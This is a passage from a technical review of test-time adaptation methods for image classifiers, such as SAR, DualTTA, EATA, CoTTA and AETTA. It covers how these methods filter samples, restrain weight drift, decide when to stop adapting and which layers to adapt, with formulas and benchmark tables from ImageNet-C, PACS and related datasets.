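δ = ρ·∇H(θ)/‖∇H(θ)‖, then θ ← θ − η∇H(θ + δ).

SAR temporarily moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises entropy fastest, computes a new gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. If the low entropy depended on exact weight values, the temporary move raises it sharply, and the new gradient steers the model away from those values. In a flat region, where small weight changes barely affect entropy, a single noisy update should do less harm.

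Flatness alone can't rule out collapse, because a model that confidently gives the same answer to every input will still do so after a small change to its weights. SAR therefore tracks a moving average of the entropy and resets the adapted weights to their source values if that average becomes very low.

Niu and colleagues tested SAR on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with the images arriving class by class. With a ViT, SAR averaged 58.0% accuracy, compared with 29.9% for the frozen model, 47.3% for Tent and 49.9% for EATA. In a separate breakdown, the entropy filter raised accuracy from 47.6% to 53.1%, the search for flat minima to 54.5%, and the weight reset to 58.2%. All of the reset's gain came from snow and frost, where accuracy recovered from about 20% to nearly 50%.

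With a group-normalized ResNet-50, the reset did not improve average accuracy, though SAR did badly on some corruptions. SAR's accuracy was 7.1% on images with elastic distortion, against 18.7% for the frozen model, and 23.9% on snow, against 40.4%. A threshold on average entropy evidently misses some failures. A later version, SAR², described in *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), also uses a stored bank of class prototypes to regularize the network's internal features so that they don't collapse.

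### Raising entropy on suspected errors

If a filter could identify wrong predictions, a method could use them for adaptation instead of ignoring them. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) extended EATA with a term that minimizes or maximizes entropy depending on the sample, to correct the model's confidence. DualTTA, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2026, makes this contrast its main principle, lowering entropy on predictions it judges likely to be correct and raising it on those it judges likely to be wrong.

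DualTTA makes this judgment by testing how the prediction responds to two changes. One cuts the image into patches and shuffles them, which destroys the shape of an object but keeps its texture. The other adds random noise to the mean and standard deviation of each channel in an intermediate layer, which imitates a change of style but keeps the content. For each change, DualTTA measures how much probability the originally predicted class loses. Call the losses d_shuffle and d_style. The image counts as

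- likely correct if d_shuffle > 0.4 and d_style < 0.7,
- likely incorrect if d_shuffle < 0.4 and d_style > 0.7.

A prediction of "dog" that survives shuffling but disappears after a change of style probably relied on something other than the dog. DualTTA ignores images that meet neither pair of conditions. Its loss is

L = (weighted entropy of likely correct images) − 0.5·(weighted entropy of likely incorrect images),

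so lowering L raises the entropy of the second group.

In the earlier example, an ordinary entropy step raised the logit for a horse that the model mislabeled "dog" from 0.405 to about 0.503. Without the sample weights, DualTTA's step would instead lower the logit to about 0.357 and the probability of "dog" from 0.60 to 0.59. Repeated small steps would move the logit towards zero but not past it. They can make the model less sure of "dog", but they use no information that the right answer is "horse".

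On 50,000 ImageNet-C images with impulse noise, 71% of the predictions DualTTA classed as likely correct were right, and 82% of those it classed as likely incorrect were wrong. This is better than an entropy filter alone, but DualTTA still reinforces many errors and weakens some correct predictions.

Nguyen and colleagues also retested the older methods. For PACS and Office-Home, they trained on one domain and adapted to each of the other three, which is harder than the usual DomainBed protocol of training on three. These are average accuracies, with ImageNet-C at the highest severity and a group-normalized ResNet-50 in its first column:

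| Method | PACS | Office-Home | ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-adaptation baseline | 72.3% | 59.1% | 31.4% | 39.8% |
| Tent | 75.0% | 61.1% | 20.9% | 53.0% |
| EATA | 72.5% | 52.3% | 45.4% | 62.4% |
| SAR | 73.3% | 59.8% | 40.5% | 54.0% |
| DualTTA | 76.0% | 61.5% | 41.8% | 63.0% |

EATA did very well on corrupted images but scored almost seven points below the frozen model on Office-Home. Tent, which has no filter, beat both EATA and SAR on the two datasets with style changes. EATA may have done worse there because its redundancy threshold needs a different value for each dataset. DualTTA had the best average in three of the four columns, but it led Tent by only 0.4 points on Office-Home. With the ResNet-50, DualTTA's accuracy on fog was 20.7%, below the frozen model's 34.0%.

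Raising entropy accounts for only a small part of DualTTA's results. Without it, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5% on PACS and from 61.5% to 61.1% on Office-Home. Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing better samples for ordinary entropy minimization.

### Penalizing changes to important weights

Filtering out every wrong prediction would not prevent all the damage, because learning from a narrow set of images can harm a model even when every label is correct. Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023), in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, adapted a ResNet-50 with Tent on 40,000 images with a single type of corruption, then tested it on 10,000 other images with each type of corruption. A higher learning rate improved accuracy on the same and similar corruptions but lowered it on the others and on clean images. The same thing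 happened with supervised fine-tuning, which used correct labels. These results are a reason to limit how far the model's weights move.

EATA does this with a penalty on weight changes, in addition to its filter. A uniform penalty would restrict all parameters equally, though some matter much more than others to the source model's predictions. EATA measures this importance with Fisher information, which reflects how strongly a model's predictions respond to a small change in each parameter. Before adaptation, it runs the source model on Q unlabeled images that resemble the training data and computes

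F_j = (1/Q) Σ_x (∂ℓ(x)/∂θ_j)², with ℓ(x) = −log p_ŷ(x).

Here ŷ is the source model's own predicted class. F_j is large if a small change to parameter j would strongly affect the model's confidence in its answers on familiar images. The full loss for an image is then

L = S(x)·H(x) + β Σ_j F_j (θ_j − θ_(0,j))²,

where S(x) now includes the redundancy test and θ_(0,j) is the source value of parameter j. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

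In a simplified case, the entropy loss pushes a parameter in one direction with a constant gradient of size g. The penalty pulls it back with a gradient of 2βF_j times its distance from the source value, where F_j is the parameter's Fisher information, so the parameter stops at a distance of g/(2βF_j). A parameter with a hundred times the Fisher information stops a hundred times closer to its source value.

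On ImageNet-C, with the model restored before each corruption, the average error was about 52% with or without the penalty, which mainly preserved accuracy on clean images. When Niu and colleagues ran all 15 corruptions without restoring the model, EATA's average error was still about 52%, while Tent's accuracy on both clean and corrupted images fell towards zero after the first three corruptions. EATA uses both the filter and the penalty, so that comparison doesn't separate their effects. On CCC-Medium, the penalty made a clear difference, as EATA's accuracy stayed well above that of the frozen ResNet-50, while ETA, which has the filter but not the penalty, fell far below it.

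The main weakness is that F_j measures importance only for the source data. A parameter that matters for photos may need to change for sketches, but the penalty still holds it back. Another parameter may have little effect on photos and so remain free to move in a harmful direction. EATA also needs source images. A few hundred unlabeled ones are enough, but Marsden and colleagues point out that even these may not be available.

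### A slow teacher and random restoration

CoTTA, from 2022, uses two copies of the model. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, designed it for streams in which the type of shift keeps changing. A "student" learns by gradient steps to match the predictions of a "teacher", whose weights θ′ are a moving average of the student's weights θ:

θ′ ← αθ′ + (1 − α)θ.

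The teacher makes the final predictions. When the source model has low confidence in its prediction for an image, the teacher averages its own predictions over several randomly altered copies of that image.

Suppose α is 0.999 and the student suddenly shifts to new weights and stays there. The teacher moves about 1% of the way towards them in 10 steps and about 63% in 1,000 steps, so averaging only delays lasting errors.

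This is why CoTTA also returns some of the student's weights to their source values. After each gradient step, every individual weight has a probability q of being restored:

θ_j ← θ_(0,j) with probability q, and otherwise θ_j stays as it is.

In most of their experiments, Wang and colleagues set q, the probability of restoring a weight at each step, to 0.01, so CoTTA restores each weight once every 100 steps on average. CoTTA can adapt all the weights in the network, whereas Tent and EATA change only the normalization parameters.

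On CIFAR-10-C, with all 15 corruptions in sequence, the frozen model had an average error of 43.5% and Tent had 20.7%. The teacher alone reduced the error to 18.3%. Adding averaging over altered copies reduced it to 17.4%, and then adding random restoration reduced it to 16.2%. Restoration helped more on later corruptions. It lowered the error on low-contrast images, twelfth in the sequence, from 13.6% to 10.6%, but made almost no difference on the first three.

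Restoration undoes useful updates along with harmful ones because it doesn't distinguish between them. It also doesn't guarantee stability over longer streams. When *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* repeated the CIFAR-10-C sequence 100 times, CoTTA's accuracy eventually declined even with a smoothing factor of 0.9999, which moves the teacher only 0.01% of the way towards the student at each step.

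### Averaging with the source weights

ROID, the method that Marsden and colleagues proposed in response to their fine-tuning result, pulls all the adapted weights back a little at every step:

θ ← αθ + (1 − α)θ_0.

This requires only a stored copy of the normalization parameters, not source images. Marsden and colleagues cite earlier evidence that averaging two networks works when both lie in the same low-loss region, as models adapted from the same starting weights usually do. Otherwise, the averaged network can be useless. ROID also gives more weight to confident and varied predictions and adjusts its outputs for changes in how common each class is.

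Marsden and colleagues tested the averaging on its own by adding it to Tent in their experiment with single corruptions. Tent still adapted well to the corruption it was learning from, but it no longer lost much accuracy on the others. Most of the forgetting on clean images also disappeared.

The formula also limits how far a weight can move to fit the new data. Suppose every gradient step would move a weight by the same amount u, and let α be 0.99. If d is the weight's distance from its source value, each step changes it to 0.99·(d + u), so the distance grows towards 99u but never exceeds it. If the best value for the new data lies 300u away, the weight never reaches it, even if every update is correct. Raising α to 0.999 moves the limit to 999u, which leaves more room for useful learning but also for errors. CoTTA's random restoration with q = 0.01 also has a limit of 99u on average, since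 restoring 1% of the weights at each step reduces the average distance by 1%.

Pulling the weights back toward their starting values can keep persistent errors from growing without bound, but it can't remove them. The weights settle where the pull balances the updates, and if the updates are consistently wrong, the adapted model can still be worse than the source model.

### How the filters fare one image at a time

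Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, retested several of the older methods in a setting where gradients are especially noisy. The model took one gradient step per image and went through all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity without being restored. Each corruption had 50,000 images, either shuffled or grouped by class. The ResNet-50 used group normalization. Average accuracies over ten runs were:

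| Method | ResNet-50, shuffled | ResNet-50, by class | ViT, shuffled | ViT, by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 1.3% | 1.7% | 47.9% | 48.9% |
| EATA | 27.3% | 7.6% | 59.9% | 9.1% |
| SAR | 12.7% | 21.6% | 59.2% | 50.4% |

Niu and colleagues measured 30.6% accuracy for a frozen ResNet-50 of this type and 29.9% for a frozen ViT. With the ResNet-50, EATA and SAR both scored below 30.6% for either order of images. On the shuffled stream, SAR reached 44.5% on the third corruption but stayed below 20% on all the later ones. When Hwang and colleagues restored the source model before each corruption, EATA averaged 38.2% and SAR 35.9%, so most of the loss built up from one corruption to the next.

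EATA's redundancy test may explain its poor results on images grouped by class. During a long run of dogs, the running average of predictions soon resembles a "dog" prediction, and the test starts to drop images that the model correctly labels "dog". The remaining images are those the model has confidently assigned to another class, and most of those labels are wrong. Hwang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

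Hwang and colleagues compared these methods with their own method, OriTTA, but they used the official code and the published settings for single images. OriTTA averaged 40.8% with the ResNet-50 on the shuffled stream. It also filters samples, but by their position relative to fixed class directions in the source classifier. It regularly reclassifies a stored set of images, one per class, and restores the source weights if more than a quarter of the images receive the same label.

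## How can one tell, without labels, when the whole model should stop adapting?

Accuracy often rises during adaptation before it falls, so anyone who could detect the peak could freeze the model there and keep the gain.

In ordinary training, developers decide when to stop by using a validation set, which is a group of labeled examples kept out of training. They measure the loss on this set at intervals. The training loss usually keeps falling, but the validation loss starts to rise once the model fits chance patterns in its training data, and the developers stop there. Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, call this method arguably the gold standard, but note that a small validation set gives a noisy estimate, while a large one leaves fewer examples for training. In one of their tests, on measurements of cell nuclei, they set aside 60 of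 their 200 examples, and the validation loss fell throughout, so it gave no signal to stop.

Labeled source data, where a developer still has them, are a poor substitute for the missing test labels because they show how well the model does on the old domain. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) tested accuracy on held-out source images as an estimate of accuracy on a stream of ImageNet-C corruptions. Across six adaptation methods, the estimates were off by 26 percentage points on average. Source accuracy fell when adaptation failed badly, but it greatly overestimated accuracy on the corrupted images when adaptation was working.

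### Gradients that stop agreeing

Mahsereci and colleagues proposed a stopping rule that needs no extra data, only the gradients that training computes anyway. Far from a minimum of the loss, most examples push a weight in the same direction. Near the minimum, the pushes scatter around zero, and their average mostly reflects which examples happened to be in the batch. For each weight k, the rule compares the average with the scatter:

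f_k = m·g_k²/s_k²,

where m is the number of examples in the batch, g_k is their average gradient and s_k² is the variance of the individual gradients. If the true gradient is zero, f_k is about 1 on average. Training stops when the mean of f_k over all the weights drops below 1.

Suppose a batch has 64 examples and the individual gradients have a standard deviation of 1. An average gradient of 0.5 gives f_k = 16, which is a clear signal. An average of 0.1 gives f_k = 0.64, which could easily occur by chance.

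On handwritten digits, with ordinary training in small batches, this rule did at least as well as a validation set of 10,000 images, partly because the model could train on those images too. The rule assumes that training passes through a better model on its way to the minimum of the training loss. When Mahsereci and colleagues built a problem where this wasn't true, the rule stopped too early. When they applied the rule to each weight separately, about half the network's weights had stopped learning by the end of training, and the test loss was about the same as before. They also describe, but don't test at length, a variant in which a stopped weight can start learning again.

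Forouzesh and Thiran (2021), in *Disparity Between Batches as a Signal for Early Stopping*, measure the distance ‖g_1 − g_2‖ between the gradients of two batches. A gradient step on the first batch usually lowers the loss on the second by less than a step on the second batch itself would. Forouzesh and Thiran derive an upper limit on this shortfall that grows with the distance, so a rising distance suggests that the model is learning things specific to each batch. On a small set of knee scans, stopping after the distance had risen for five epochs (passes through the training data) gave slightly better results than cross-validation.

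The choice of measure matters a lot. Forouzesh and Thiran also trained a network on digits after randomizing half the labels. Stopping by the cosine between gradients gave a test error of 35.7%, compared with 17.9% for cross-validation and 25.7% with no early stopping. The layer-by-layer rule examined later also uses a cosine, but between different vectors.

All these experiments used labels from outside the model, even if some were wrong. Random label errors pull the weights in conflicting directions, so gradients disagree more as the model starts to memorize the errors. But a model's own mistakes can be perfectly consistent with each other, so training on them may not increase this disagreement.

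For example, suppose the two-class classifier from earlier adds an offset to the logit of every image, and labels all nine images in a batch "dog", with three logits at 0.2, three at 0.4 and three at 0.6. Every image's entropy gradient pushes the offset further towards "dog", and f for the offset is about 55. A rule that stops adaptation when f is below 1 would let it continue, no matter how many of the images show horses.

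### A low loss with a useless classifier

The minimum of an unsupervised loss may not be a good place to stop, which makes detecting it less useful. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, give an example with one-dimensional inputs and two equally common classes. The classes have means of 1 and −1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary is at 0, where the classifier gets about 16% of inputs wrong.

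Bar and colleagues started from this boundary and used test data with no shift, so no adaptation was needed. Even so, the boundary with the lowest average entropy was far to one side, where the classifier gave every input the same label.

The reason is again that entropy is low far from the boundary. Suppose the logit is 2(x − b), where b is the boundary's position. With b = 0, inputs at 1 and −1 each have an entropy of about 0.37. Moving b to 5 reduces both entropies to 0.003 or less, but raises the error rate to about 50%.

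In supervised training, the training and validation losses measure the same kind of error on different examples. Entropy and accuracy are different quantities, and accuracy can rise at first as entropy falls, then drop while entropy keeps falling. A convergence test can therefore detect when entropy has almost stopped falling, but not whether accuracy peaked a thousand steps earlier.

### Distance from the source model

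Reith, Franzen and colleagues (2025), in *SelfAdapt*, observed this separation on microscope images. They adapted Cellpose, a widely used model that outlines individual cells, to new kinds of images. They trained it for up to 25,000 steps on a whole unlabeled dataset rather than a stream, using pseudo-labels from a teacher and a penalty for moving away from the source weights.

In a run on cell nuclei, the model's mean confidence rose throughout, even after the segmentation had started to get worse. Reith and colleagues also measured how much the predictions varied between altered copies of an image. This variation rose and fell, but its turning points didn't match the point of best performance.

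They settled on two measures that compare the current model with the source model. The first is a check on consistency:

missed share = (cells found by the source model but not by the current one) / (cells found by the source model).

The second uses the features E(x) that the network computes at its bottleneck, the narrow middle part of the network:

D = average of ‖E_t(x) − E_0(x)‖,

where E_t comes from the current model and E_0 from the source model. One rule stops when the missed share reaches 0.05, and the other when D reaches 0.5.

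These are average precision scores on three datasets. A predicted cell counts as correct if it overlaps a real one closely enough. The last column gives the best score during the run, which Reith and colleagues could find only by using the test labels.

| Starting model and dataset | Before adaptation | Missed-cell rule | Feature-distance rule | Best point in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, LiveCell | 0.415 | 0.480 | 0.503 | 0.538 |
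| General, TissueNet cytoplasm | 0.324 | 0.394 | 0.391 | 0.395 |
| General, TissueNet nuclei | 0.603 | 0.759 | 0.754 | 0.760 |
| Fine-tuned, LiveCell | 0.695 | 0.693 | 0.704 | 0.705 |
| Fine-tuned, TissueNet cytoplasm | 0.750 | 0.752 | 0.755 | 0.763 |

Both rules captured nearly all the possible gain for the general models on TissueNet. On LiveCell, the feature-distance rule captured 72% of that gain and the missed-cell rule 53%. When Reith and colleagues started from a model already fine-tuned on LiveCell, the missed-cell rule left it very slightly worse.

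Both measures rise steadily during adaptation whether or not the changes are useful, so they don't detect harm directly, and the decision to stop depends on the thresholds. Reith and colleagues set these by comparing a single run on TissueNet nuclei with labeled test performance. The thresholds carried over reasonably well to the other datasets, but setting them required labels once. Reith and colleagues also tuned the strength of the weight penalty for each model and dataset, between 0.00001 and 0.01, and this strength presumably affects how fast the features drift.

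Another weakness of the missed-cell rule is that it treats everything the source model found as a real cell. If the source model tends to split one cell into several, a better model will appear to miss some of the pieces. Reith and colleagues recommend the feature distance in such cases.

### Stopping when the search settles

Stopping can also save computation. This is the main purpose of the stopping rule in PACE, a method that Sójka, Cygert and Masana (2026) describe in *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation*. PACE computes no gradients, so it can run on small devices and adapt models with low-precision weights.

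PACE keeps a normal distribution over vectors of 2,304 numbers. A fixed random projection turns each vector into changes to the 24,576 normalization parameters of a ViT. For every batch, PACE draws 28 vectors, tries each one, and moves the distribution towards those with the lowest loss. The loss combines entropy with a measure of how far the network's internal statistics are from their values on source images.

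Let m_t be the mean of the distribution after batch t. PACE stops adapting when

‖m_t − m_(t−1)‖ / ‖m_(t−1)‖ < 0.045,

and fixes the model at m_t. From then on, each batch needs one pass through the network instead of 28. PACE continues to record the mean and variance of the values in the network's first layer. Adaptation doesn't affect these values, so a large change in them suggests that the images themselves have changed. PACE then resumes its search, starting from whichever of its stored solutions for earlier domains gives the lowest loss on the new batch.

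On ImageNet-C, PACE adapted on about half the batches, which cut the running time from 10.3 hours to 5.4. It reached 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% when it never stopped adapting and 55.5% for the frozen model. With a threshold of 0.125, PACE stopped much sooner, adapting on 4.8% of batches, and its accuracy fell to 61.5%.

Sójka and colleagues also ran the corruptions five times in a row. PACE's accuracy stayed at about 68% after the first round, but two competing methods that adapted on every batch also improved over the five rounds. Since a stopping rule had little damage to prevent, this experiment doesn't show whether the rule protects a model that would otherwise fail, which matters because a search can in principle settle on a bad solution.

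### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

Lee and colleagues designed AETTA to estimate accuracy itself. They run the adapted model on each batch once normally and ten times with dropout, which sets random values inside the network to zero. They then calculate how often the dropout predictions differ from the normal one.

An example shows how disagreement between versions of a model can equal their error rate. Suppose that random versions of a model label a picture "dog" 80% of the time and "horse" 20% of the time, and that 80% of such pictures show dogs and the rest show horses. A randomly chosen version is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and two randomly chosen versions disagree with the same probability. This match requires the dropout versions to behave like independently trained models. It also requires calibration, meaning that pictures with 80% of the votes for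 "dog" must be dogs 80% of the time.

A collapsing model breaks the calibration requirement. Its dropout versions increasingly agree on the same wrong answer, so disagreement falls while the error rises. Lee and colleagues correct for this with a factor that grows when the predictions concentrate on a few classes:

estimated error = (E_avg/E_max)^(−3) × disagreement,

where E_avg is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch and E_max is its largest possible value, log C for C classes. If a model with ten classes divides a whole batch evenly between two of them, E_avg/E_max is 0.30 and the factor is about 37. A disagreement of 2% then becomes an estimated error of 73%. A healthy model can get the same factor on a stream with correlated labels.

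Lee and colleagues compared AETTA with other estimates on streams that ran through all 15 corruptions. These are the average differences between estimated and true accuracy for six adaptation methods, in percentage points:

| Basis of the estimate | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on labeled source images | 14.0 | 22.3 | 26.2 |
| The model's average confidence | 15.3 | 40.7 | 19.7 |
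| AETTA | 6.0 | 5.7 | 9.2 |

Model confidence was least reliable as an estimate of accuracy where adaptation failed. For Tent on CIFAR-100-C, it was off by 58 percentage points, while AETTA's estimate was off by 6. AETTA also failed in some cases. For SoTTA, another adaptation method, its estimates on ImageNet-C were off by an average of 19 points.

An error of 6 to 9 points may still be too large for deciding when to stop. Lee and colleagues tested this by resetting the model to its source weights whenever the last five accuracy estimates were lower than the five before them, or when an estimate fell below 20%. Average accuracy over the six methods rose by 11.7 points, compared with 8.7 points from resetting at every true change of corruption, which a real system wouldn't know about.

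However, the average includes both gains and losses. Tent and EATA, which had been failing, gained 36.8 and 48.6 points, while SAR, RoTTA and SoTTA each lost between 5 and 6 points. Estimated accuracy also drops when the next corruption is harder, so a rule that reacts to any drop will sometimes discard useful adaptation.

### Alarms with a limited rate of false alarms

A noisy estimate that is checked after every batch will eventually cross almost any threshold by chance. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) uses confidence sequences to deal with this. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a single check whose timing is fixed in advance. A 95% confidence sequence gives a range at every step, and the probability that all the ranges contain the true value is at least 95%, however long the stream lasts.

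The monitor tracks the adapted model's average error since the start of the stream. It raises an alarm when the lower bound on this error exceeds the upper bound on the source model's error on source data by more than a set tolerance. In most of the experiments, the tolerance was 5 points and the probability of ever raising a false alarm was at most 20%.

Calculating the average error would require labels, so the monitor uses uncertainty instead. It flags every image for which the model's highest class probability is below some threshold. The error rate can then be written as

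error = (flagged) − (flagged but right) + (not flagged but wrong),

where each term is a share of all test images. Only the first is visible without labels. Schirmer and colleagues assume that, on average over the stream, the share of test images that are flagged but right is no greater than the same share on source data plus the share of test images that are not flagged but wrong. It follows that

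error ≥ (flagged on test data) − (flagged but right on source data).

If the monitor flags 45% of the test images, and 10% of source images are flagged even though the model gets them right, the model's error rate on the test images is at least 35%. The confidence sequence then accounts for sampling error in these percentages.

The method's main weakness is that checking its assumption takes test labels. Schirmer and colleagues checked it with withheld labels and found that it held in nearly all cases, apart from small violations early in some streams. For a frozen model under heavy noise, the assumption failed throughout. The monitor also uses 1,000 labeled source images to set its threshold, and resets it as the model adapts, because methods like Tent lower the uncertainty of all predictions. For methods that adapt only the last layer, the limit based on uncertainty was too loose to trigger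 the alarm under severe shift. Measuring the distance from each image's features to the nearest class prototype worked better.

On ImageNet-C images with the heaviest Gaussian noise, the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps for every adaptation method tested. It raised no alarm on uncorrupted ImageNet images. Schirmer and colleagues also deliberately made Tent collapse by using a very high learning rate on lightly corrupted images. The monitor detected the failure soon after the model began giving every image the same label.

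Late failures take longer to detect because the monitor averages over the whole stream. Suppose a model has a 20% error rate for 1,000 batches, the same as on source data, and then its error rate suddenly jumps to 60% and stays there. The average error rate takes another 143 batches to pass 25%. The real monitor takes even longer to raise an alarm, because it has to estimate errors without labels and allow for chance. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that such delays may be too long where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one.

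An alarm can also go off while adaptation is still helping. In a test with gradually increasing noise, the Tent-adapted model's error eventually crossed the limit, but the frozen source model's error crossed it sooner, so going back to the source model at that point would have made the predictions worse. The monitor compares the adapted model with the source model's performance on *source* data, which helps decide when to take a model offline and retrain it. Deciding whether to stop adapting requires comparing the adapted model with the source model on the same *test* data.

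### Betting on a change in entropy

Bar and colleagues use a sequential test to control adaptation. Their method, POEM, first records the entropies of the source model's predictions on unlabeled source images. For each test image j, it then calculates u_j, the share of source images with a lower entropy. Without a shift, the values of u_j are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The test works like a series of bets against this even spread. It starts with one unit of imaginary money, S_0 = 1, and updates it after each image:

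S_j = S_(j−1)·(1 + ε_j(u_j − 0.5)).

The stake ε_j lies between −2 and 2, and POEM must set it before observing u_j. With a stake of 1, u_j = 0.9 multiplies the money by 1.4, while u_j = 0.1 multiplies it by 0.6. If there is no shift, the game is fair, and the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. If entropies are consistently higher than on source data, POEM can learn to bet on high values of u_j, and the money grows quickly.

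POEM uses the same bets to choose a target entropy Z for each image. The ideal target would match the two distributions, so that an image with the median entropy in the test stream would have the median source entropy as its target. The loss is

L = ½(H − Z)²,

where H is the entropy of the current prediction. Treating Z as fixed, the gradient is (H − Z)∇H, which is the ordinary entropy gradient multiplied by the gap between the current entropy and the target. If H is 0.9 and Z is 0.3, the factor is 0.6. As the entropies approach those on source data, the factor shrinks towards zero and adaptation slows down without any separate stopping rule. If the model becomes more confident than it was on source data, the factor turns negative and the step raises the entropy again.

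In the one-dimensional example from earlier, POEM left the boundary close to 0 when there was no shift. When Bar and colleagues moved all the inputs by 1, POEM restored roughly the original accuracy. In both cases, entropy minimization ended with a classifier that gave every input the same label.

POEM collects evidence of a change in entropy, which, as Schirmer and colleagues point out, may or may not reduce accuracy. Matching entropies doesn't guarantee correct labels either, since a model that swapped "dog" and "horse" on every image would have the same entropies as before. Bar and colleagues assume a covariate shift in which every test input is a transformed source input. Under this assumption, it is reasonable to hope for the original confidence after a mild change in brightness. But severe noise destroys information, so lower confidence may be appropriate for such images.

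### What a few purchased labels change

Sometimes an operator can pay a person to label a few test images. In *WISE-ATTA*, Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026) study when to request a label and for which image, given at most one label per batch and only in some batches. They request a label when a batch contains unusually many confident predictions compared with recent batches. They then pick the image whose prediction differs most from that of a slowly changing average of the model. They aim to correct the model where it is still changing, at a time when it is stable enough to use the correction.

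Even very few labels helped. With one label for every five batches of 64 images, the error of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R fell from 58.0% to 53.9%, and the error of a ViT on ImageNet-K, another set with natural shifts, fell from 66.8% to 59.1%. Labeling 60% of the batches was nearly as good as labeling all of them. However, Huzaifa and colleagues found that methods of this kind got much worse when the labels came late.

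WISE-ATTA uses its labels to improve the updates and has no rule for ending adaptation. The labels could also serve as a small validation set, but the sample would be biased because WISE-ATTA selects images whose predictions are changing. Randomly chosen images would allow a direct comparison between the adapted and frozen models. Suppose an operator labels 200 of them, and exactly one of the two models is right on 40. If the frozen model is right on 28 of those and the adapted model on 12, adaptation has lowered accuracy by 8 points on this sample, and a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. But at one label per five batches, collecting 200 labels takes 1,000 batches, and ETA's accuracy peaked after about 200 batches.

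## Does it matter which layers adapt?

Most methods described so far adapt the same layers throughout. For example, Tent changes every normalization layer, and SHOT changes the whole feature encoder. Adapting fewer layers might preserve more of what the source model learned, but this only helps if those layers can correct the shift. Researchers first tested the idea in fine-tuning, where they could use labels to check directly whether they had chosen the right layers.

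### Surgical fine-tuning

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned pretrained networks on small labeled datasets from a new domain. Updating one well-chosen part of a network matched or beat updating all of it, and the best part depended on the kind of shift. Updating the first layers worked best for input-level shifts such as noise and blur, which change the pixels but not the objects. Middle blocks worked best for feature-level shifts, where a familiar class contains new subtypes, such as species of bear that were missing from the training data. The last layer worked best for output-level shifts, which change how an image's features relate to its label.

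An invented example shows why the choice of layer can matter. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes max(0, x − 2), where x is the brightness of a spot in the image. Brightness values of 2, 3 and 4 give outputs of 0, 1 and 2. A dim camera halves the brightness to 1, 1.5 and 2, and the unit now outputs 0 every time. Later layers can't recover the differences in brightness, because the first layer has removed them. Changing the unit to max(0, 2x − 2) restores the original outputs, so the later layers don't need to change.

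Now suppose the images stay the same but someone swaps the labels "dog" and "horse". The features are still useful, and exchanging two rows of weights in the last layer fixes the problem. But test-time adaptation cannot detect this shift, because the unlabeled images are unchanged. The finding about last layers therefore does not apply directly to test-time adaptation.

The findings for input-level and feature-level shifts might carry over to adaptation without labels, but that isn't guaranteed, because a layer that could repair the shift might still learn something harmful.

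### One block at a time

Sahoo and colleagues tested this on DomainBed with a ResNet-18. They adapted one of its four blocks at a time, kept the other three frozen, and compared the accuracy with the frozen source model's. They did this on all sixteen shifts, once with pseudo-labels and once with the SHOT loss, which makes 128 combinations.

No block was best on every shift. Adapting the same block could help on one shift and hurt on another from the same dataset, even though the classes were the same. The best block also depended on the loss, differing between pseudo-labels and SHOT on six of the sixteen shifts. Two of those six were in Office-Home, where no block changed accuracy much, so the ranking there could easily be chance. Sahoo and colleagues saw the same general pattern with a ResNet-50.

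They then looked more closely at six shifts: the cartoons and sketches in PACS, the SUN09 photographs in VLCS, and three of the four camera sites in TerraIncognita. They compared five ways of adapting the ResNet-18. Four appear below, and the fifth, their own selection rule, comes later. The results are averages over the six shifts and both losses.

| What adapts | Accuracy during adaptation | Accuracy on held-out target data | Forgetting |
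|---|---|---|---|
| Best block, chosen in hindsight | 64.1% | 63.9% | 28.7 points |
| Worst block, chosen in hindsight | 43.5% | 38.7% | 39.9 points |
| A random block at each step | 53.1% | 49.1% | 13.1 points |
| All blocks | 53.6% | 46.5% | 31.3 points |

The best and worst blocks differ by more than 20 points. The best block's held-out accuracy, measured with the final weights, is almost the same as its accuracy during adaptation. When all blocks adapted, held-out accuracy was 7 points lower than accuracy during adaptation, which suggests the model was getting worse towards the end of the stream.

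Sahoo and colleagues suggest that adapting all four blocks does badly because it includes the worst one. That can't be the full explanation, since adapting all four was 10 points more accurate than adapting the worst block alone and caused less forgetting. When several blocks adapt together, each may need to change less to lower the loss, or useful changes in one may offset damage from another. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

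Choosing the best block did little to prevent forgetting. Source accuracy fell 28.7 points, nearly as much as when adapting everything. It fell only 13.1 points with the random method, probably because that method spread its updates across blocks. Suppose every step moves the chosen block by a distance u in a constant direction. After 1,000 steps, adapting one fixed block moves it by 1,000u. The random method moves each of the four blocks by about 250u, and the whole network by about √4 × 250u = 500u. Because the random method draws a new block at every step, its result doesn't show what would happen if a developer picked one block at random and kept it.

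### What hindsight selection can and can't show

Sahoo and colleagues used the test labels to find the best and worst blocks, but a real system wouldn't have those labels. The 64.1% therefore shows how much a good choice could gain, but not that any method can make that choice. It also isn't a strict upper limit, because it covers only methods that adapt a single block for the whole stream. The study tested each of the four blocks alone and all four together, which leaves ten of the fifteen possible combinations untested. A rule that switched between blocks or stopped adapting at the right time could also, in principle, do better.

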